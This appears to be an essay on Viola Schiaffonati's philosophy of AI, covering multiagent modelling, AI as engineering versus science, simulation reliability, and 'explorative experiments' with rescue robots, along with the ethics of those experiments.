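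Members of the group did build related systems, one of which comes close to an operational representation. Scientists often have several models of a process, each of which captures only part of it. Amigoni describes a method that gives each partial model its own software agent and has the agents negotiate. Their agreement serves as a more complete model. He and other colleagues applied the method to how the body regulates glucose and insulin, and later to heart rate. His 2008 paper with Schiaffonati, *A Multiagent Approach to Modelling Complex Phenomena*, treats the idea more generally.

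Negotiation is one way for agents with different methods to settle their disagreements. In *Main Publications*, Amigoni dates the journal article on the physiological system to March 2003, the same year as the framework. The system would have been a more concrete test case than the scientific agency, although its purpose was to model and regulate a process rather than to discover anything.

Schiaffonati worked on Minerva, whose agents cooperate to arrange a virtual museum from a set of works and the spaces available to display them. The group made versions for archaeological and design museums, and another for objects found on Isola Comacina, an island in Lake Como. According to her curriculum vitae, Schiaffonati led two projects in this area, in 2005 and 2007, funded by Italy's National Research Council. Amigoni cites Minerva as part of an "operational approach to creativity" that partially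 represents the creative process as well as its results. This goes further than the plan of 2000, but Minerva arranges museums, which is a very different task from discovering scientific laws.

The closest thing to an assistant agency was a team of mobile robots with sensors for monitoring electromagnetic fields. Amigoni mentions no machine that played both roles in a loop. In another 2007 work, he and Schiaffonati examined multiagent simulations of biological processes and warned that weak validation makes the results hard to trust. The warning also applies to circular evolution, where an unreliable result would become a tool for producing the next one.

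### Agent-run science today

Other researchers now also expect cooperating agents to take part in science. *Agentic Discovery* (2025) predicts that federations of agents will work together to augment or replace humans in scientific processes. Schiaffonati's assistant agency was meant to augment scientists, while replacing them is closer to the older ambition of machines that make discoveries on their own. *Collective Intelligence* (2025), a review of multiagent systems for scientific discovery, holds that they can emulate a team of human researchers by dividing up information processing and checking results through discussion. Such discussion could help agents with different methods settle their disagreements, as negotiation does in Amigoni's systems.

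*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) provides the kind of example that her test lacked. Mario Krenn's programs design physics experiments. To understand the designs better, his group turned to the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can recognize characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation. This led them to write Theseus, an algorithm that represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs and simplifies them so that people can usually see at once why they work. Krenn and Champion also suggest that AI could help philosophers of science by testing different rules of research in simulated worlds, which would be a case of paradigm implementation.

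Scientists do not always come to understand a machine's results, however. Krenn and his colleagues spent half a year analysing new AI-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors and still could not see the overall idea behind them. In a scientific agency, such a result could go back into the machine as a working tool before any scientist understood it.

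## From AI as science to AI as engineering

In November 2008 Schiaffonati spoke at a workshop on philosophy and engineering at the Royal Academy of Engineering in London. Using AI as her example, she argued that the philosophy of engineering should be partly independent of the philosophy of science, because it has different problems and can use a different method. Many people regarded engineering as merely applied science, and so treated its philosophy as the part of the philosophy of science that studies how engineers apply theories.

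Following the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, Schiaffonati described AI as both a science that studies intelligence in general and an engineering discipline that designs systems to meet a specification. Achieving one aim doesn't always achieve the other. Suppose a company wants a program that buys spare parts in online auctions below a set price. The engineer has succeeded once the program does this reliably, even if it only follows the rule "never bid more than 80% of the list price". A scientist would still want to know whether the program's success is a sign of intelligence.

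Schiaffonati took from Daniel Dennett the question of how a capacity such as perception, knowledge or reasoning is possible for any system, human or not. AI researchers answer it by designing a system that has the capacity and then working out which of the system's features are essential for it.

She then offered two hypotheses about the philosophy of engineering. The first is that it deals with specific problems. AI researchers had lost interest in general questions about intelligence and concentrated on performance in tasks such as taking part in an electronic auction. Philosophers sometimes lost interest in the answers, which were hard to apply to anything else. The second is that it can add experimental verification to conceptual analysis, argument and formal logic. A philosopher can test a hypothesis about a mental process by having someone build a system that implements it.

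These hypotheses are in tension. If engineers can learn nothing about other bidders from the features of an auction program, building it shows only that this program can bid. To find out which features are essential, they would have to remove parts of the program or compare it with programs that do the same job in other ways. Schiaffonati mentions this step but gives no example.

### What a working program verifies

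Schiaffonati holds that designing a system that implements a hypothesis about a cognitive process is enough to verify the "functioning" of the hypothesis. A working program shows that the process can produce the behaviour, which matters if someone has argued that it couldn't, but it doesn't show that people use the same process. A program that plays strong chess by searching millions of positions is no evidence that grandmasters do so. Two programs based on incompatible theories might both work, even though the theories could not both be true of the human mind.

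A claim about people needs further evidence, such as a match between the program's errors and people's errors. Ranney and Thagard looked for such evidence by comparing changes in ECHO's activations with changes in a physics student's confidence.

A program's failure is not decisive either, because a programmer usually has to add details to a theory, such as ECHO's weights, before it can run as a program. Schiaffonati sets aside the problem of how a theory is realized in a computer model, though she says it is neither unimportant nor easy. But the problem bears directly on her proposal, since the added details may be responsible for a program's success or failure. She also writes of "trying out" a theory, which is a better description of what a program can do than "verifying" it.

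### The argument with Verdicchio

Schiaffonati developed these ideas with Mario Verdicchio, then at the University of Bergamo. In *The influence of engineering theory and practice on philosophy of AI*, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio (2013) argue roughly as follows:

1. People placed the philosophy of AI within the philosophy of science because they saw AI as a science of intelligence.
2. AI is also engineering, and in some respects the engineering side now predominates.
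3. This changes the questions of the philosophy of AI. Philosophers used to ask what any system, human or artificial, needs in order to do x. They now ask what an artificial system needs, and x is usually a very specific task.
4. It also changes the method, because researchers use artefacts to find new hypotheses as well as to check existing ones.
5. The concepts of the philosophy of science are not sufficient for judging what researchers learn in this way.

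They conclude that the field's place within the philosophy of science must be reconsidered and that the philosophy of engineering should influence the field, though they do not reject the contribution of the philosophy of science. They also expect the philosophy of AI to help found the philosophy of engineering, which was still taking shape.

The history they give supports the first two premises fairly well. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, imitated how people solve problems. Early AI therefore had a scientific subject but not yet a scientific method, since researchers began to accept rigorous experimental procedures only in the mid-1980s. By 2009 the most widely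 used textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defined AI as the design of systems that act rationally rather than like human beings.

The third premise is less convincing today. Language models now perform many tasks that nobody specified one by one, and philosophers again argue about what such systems understand. Even in 2013, a textbook definition in terms of rational action left philosophers with the general question of what rationality is.

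Schiaffonati and Verdicchio cite the 2003 paper as a framework they rely on, then say that it needs revising because new fields have emerged. They do not name it as a paper that took the place of the field for granted. In 2003 Schiaffonati had put the philosophy of AI within the philosophy of information, and had complained that the usual model of a "philosophy of" a science was too narrow for it. The 2013 criticism therefore fits the wider tradition better than it fits her own paper.

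Schiaffonati and Verdicchio don't revise the table, and it isn't obvious what a revised version would look like. The old table relates two disciplines, philosophy and AI. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio examine how a change within AI affects the philosophy of AI, a relation the table doesn't include.

### The simulated market

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio support the last two premises with the example of software agents that trade. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the amount they bid. A bidding agent must therefore estimate what the item is worth and what its rivals will offer. The auction house's rules still limit what can happen.

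Researchers have also simulated markets with almost no rules, in which sellers change their prices freely and buyers look for the best offer. Sellers with plausible strategies often fell into price wars that reduced their revenues. More sophisticated sellers that learned from experience could avoid these wars, but the theorems covered only one learner facing fixed opponents. When several agents learned at once, the simulated market could become chaotic. This supports the fourth premise well, because the researchers learned something from the simulation that they had not known when they wrote the agents' strategies.

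Schiaffonati and Verdicchio also imagine traders who have used a pricing strategy for five years in a market with four competitors. Researchers simulate the strategy for fifty years with hundreds of competitors and notice a pattern that repeats every decade. Five years of real data could not have revealed this pattern, so the simulation has produced a new hypothesis.

The pattern might not occur in a real market. People usually trust a simulation because it rests on a well-founded theory or because they can compare its results with data, but neither reason applies here. Amigoni and Schiaffonati had raised a similar worry about simulations in biology. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio propose replacing verification with reliability, which comes in degrees. Reasons for thinking a result reliable include the past success of the modelling technique, agreement with accepted data, successful predictions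 and practical accomplishments. They call simulations of this kind "explorative experiments", a term Schiaffonati later used more broadly.

These reasons would not help much with the ten-year pattern. A technique that worked for four competitors may not work for hundreds, and a prediction about the next decade would take years to check. The proposal also weakens the fifth premise, because philosophers of science were already producing some of the concepts their field supposedly lacked. The idea of reliability without truth comes from Eric Winsberg, and the point that good experimental strategies can still fail comes from Ian Hacking.

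### Experiments on things people make

Schiaffonati's work on robots and other artefacts provides a better case for new concepts. In *An insightful comparison between experiments in mobile robotics and in science* (2009), Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati started from the common belief that robotics was less mature than physics, which they took as the model of a mature science. They compared experiments in physics with experiments on robots that map their surroundings and work out their own position.

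*Computing and Experiments* (Schiaffonati and Verdicchio 2013) sets out the principles behind such comparisons. Researchers should be able to compare their results with earlier ones. Other people should be able to reproduce an experiment, and repeated trials should show that the result was not due to chance. Experimenters should also explain their data and justify their conclusions. Robotics had made some progress on comparison by using public data sets, but many papers still showed only that one system did better than another, with little attempt to explain why.

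They doubt that computing can simply import these principles from physics. A robot has a function and can perform it well or badly, whereas an electron cannot be a good or bad electron. Scientists are also supposed to be independent of what they study, but the people who test a robot have usually built it. Even so, the builders often don't know in advance what the robot will do, because both it and the places where it works are complex.

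Schiaffonati and Verdicchio also criticize Newell and Simon's claim that each new machine is an experiment, which they consider naive because it ignores experimental principles. The same criticism applies to part of Schiaffonati's 2008 talk. Building a system that implements a theory is an experiment on the theory only if someone also decides what to compare the system with and what to hold constant.

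Some areas of computing do use controlled experiments. In *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, Schiaffonati (2015) found that, of the 50 most cited papers of 2003–2012 in a journal of empirical software engineering, more than a fifth presented some form of controlled experiment. One team repeated an earlier study of whether design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common programming problems, make programs easier to maintain. The team used a real programming environment instead of pen and paper, and 44 paid professionals instead of 29 volunteers. In an earlier review of ten years of conference papers on autonomous mobile robots, however, Schiaffonati, Amigoni and Verdicchio found no experiment that they could properly call controlled.

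### Explorative experiments

One could conclude that roboticists should try harder. Schiaffonati thinks that immaturity is only part of the explanation and that some of their trials belong to a different kind, the explorative experiment. She defines it as a "directly action-guiding" experiment with three further features:

- It tests an artefact, something people have built for a purpose.
- It does not test a hypothesis. It investigates what the artefact can do and how it interacts with its environment, without a proper theory to guide the investigation.
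- The experimenter cannot control all the relevant factors from the start, and exercises part of the control after putting the artefact into its environment.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls an experiment "directly action-guiding" if the experimenters are looking for an outcome that people want and are trying an intervention that people could use to get it outside the experiment. A painkiller trial is one example. Such a trial can also be strictly controlled, so an experiment can be directly action-guiding without being explorative.

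In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) adds that the experimenter is often the designer. She also says, a little more cautiously, that the initial hypotheses cannot always be stated clearly. The contrast with an ordinary controlled test is then roughly this:

| | Controlled test of a hypothesis | Explorative experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Object** | Often a natural phenomenon | A technical artefact |
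| **Starting point** | A stated hypothesis | A question about what the artefact can do |
| **Control** | Set up before the trial | Partly exercised once the artefact is in use |
| **Experimenter** | Ideally independent of the object | Often its designer |
| **Main result** | Evidence for or against the hypothesis | Knowledge of how well the artefact performs, used to improve it |

She chose "explorative" to distinguish the idea from "exploratory" experiments, which philosophers of science had already described. Friedrich Steinle, for example, used "exploratory" for early research on electromagnetism, in which scientists looked for regularities before they had a theory. Those scientists were studying nature, while Schiaffonati is concerned with artefacts.

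Her main example is a team of robots that searches a building after a gas leak and gives rescuers a map showing where the victims are. The designers can choose long-range sensors, which let the robots communicate farther but slow them down, or short-range sensors, which keep them fast but limit communication. She says nobody can tell in advance which will do better in a given building.

The designers could try both and count how many victims each team misses in the time allowed. They would also watch for problems they had not thought to measure. If the fast robots kept losing contact behind fire doors, the designers might program one robot to wait in each doorway and relay messages, then run the trial again.

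They could then run a controlled test of whether the fast robots, with the new rule, miss fewer victims than the slow ones in buildings of similar size and layout. Exploration may thus be an early stage of research that later becomes controlled. Schiaffonati accepts that exploration can suggest hypotheses for later researchers, but she argues that some of the difficulty is permanent because designers cannot anticipate everything that will matter at a disaster site. This is a good reason to doubt that controlled tests could ever fully predict a robot's performance, but it does not rule out using them to answer narrower questions.

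Her account of control "a posteriori", or after the fact, is less clear. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, allows uncontrolled experiments as long as someone intervenes and aims to learn from the result. Schiaffonati wants to keep some control, because she thinks it distinguishes experiments from other investigations. Her examples are choosing the research questions, organizing the robot's behaviour for the trial, and measuring and analysing the results. But the experimenter chooses the questions beforehand, and astronomers measure and analyse things they cannot control. The most convincing case of control after the fact is the designers' ability to change the robot between trials.

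Machine learning makes exploration more important. In the older approach, a designer writes a model of the problem and a program reasons with it. With machine learning, Schiaffonati explains, the designer chooses only a family of models, and the program builds the actual model from data. She cites a study of neural networks that help vehicles recognize places. Networks trained to categorize scenes did better than those trained to recognize objects, which the researchers discovered only by running the experiment.

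Trials outside the laboratory can also hurt people, so she applies sixteen ethical conditions that van de Poel proposed for experimental technologies. One is to increase the scale gradually, which for rescue robots could mean starting in small buildings with no victims. Another is that the subjects are informed, but researchers cannot obtain informed consent from people in an emergency. She suggests fitting the robots with lights and sounds, and perhaps asking former victims to help plan the experiments, though neither measure amounts to consent.

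### What carried over from 2003

Schiaffonati explicitly connects her later work to the framework only in the 2013 chapter, where she and Verdicchio rely on its two directions of influence. Her papers on experiments from 2013, 2015 and 2022 do not cite the 2003 paper, so any further connection is an inference.

The most plausible continuity between the early and later work is the use of artefacts to gain knowledge. This use began with paradigm implementation in 2003 and extended to testing theories in 2008 and searching for new hypotheses in 2013. The later work also resembles circular evolution, since designers of rescue robots use the results of each trial to improve the robot for the next. But trials in real buildings help the designers detect errors, a check that the 2003 proposal lacked.

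Her account of how people build AI systems is also continuous with her earlier work. The older approach she describes in 2022 is close to the one in her encyclopedia article with Somalvico and Amigoni, in which people represent the problem and judge the solution. With machine learning, the machine takes over much of the representing as well.

Other parts of the 2003 project were dropped, including Schiaffonati's hope of founding the philosophy of AI as a discipline in its own right, on the model of the philosophy of mathematics. The papers on experiments do not use the six-cell table, the scientific agency or the philosophy of information, but they do include ethics, which the table left out.

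### Recent work and reception

Schiaffonati published a book in Italian on robots, computers and experiments in 2020. Her more recent work is often about ethics. Her CV from March 2024 lists a 2023 defence of the notion of trustworthy AI, written with Giacomo Zanotti and others, and a 2024 article on wearable devices for healthy ageing. She still writes about method, as in a 2023 article with Edoardo Datteri on how engineers use computer simulations to design new robots. The CV also lists her as local coordinator of BRIO, a project on bias, risk and opacity in AI that was due to end in 2025, and as a task leader in AI4REALNET, a European project planned to run until 2026.

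At a workshop in Milan in March 2025, Zanotti said that members of the Politecnico group combine the philosophy of science and technology with tools from ethics, logic and the social sciences. The philosophy of science therefore remains part of the group's work, as Schiaffonati and Verdicchio had intended.

The clearest later use of the 2003 framework is in the 2013 chapter, which Schiaffonati co-wrote. It is unclear whether anyone outside her circle has used the table to classify work in the philosophy of AI.
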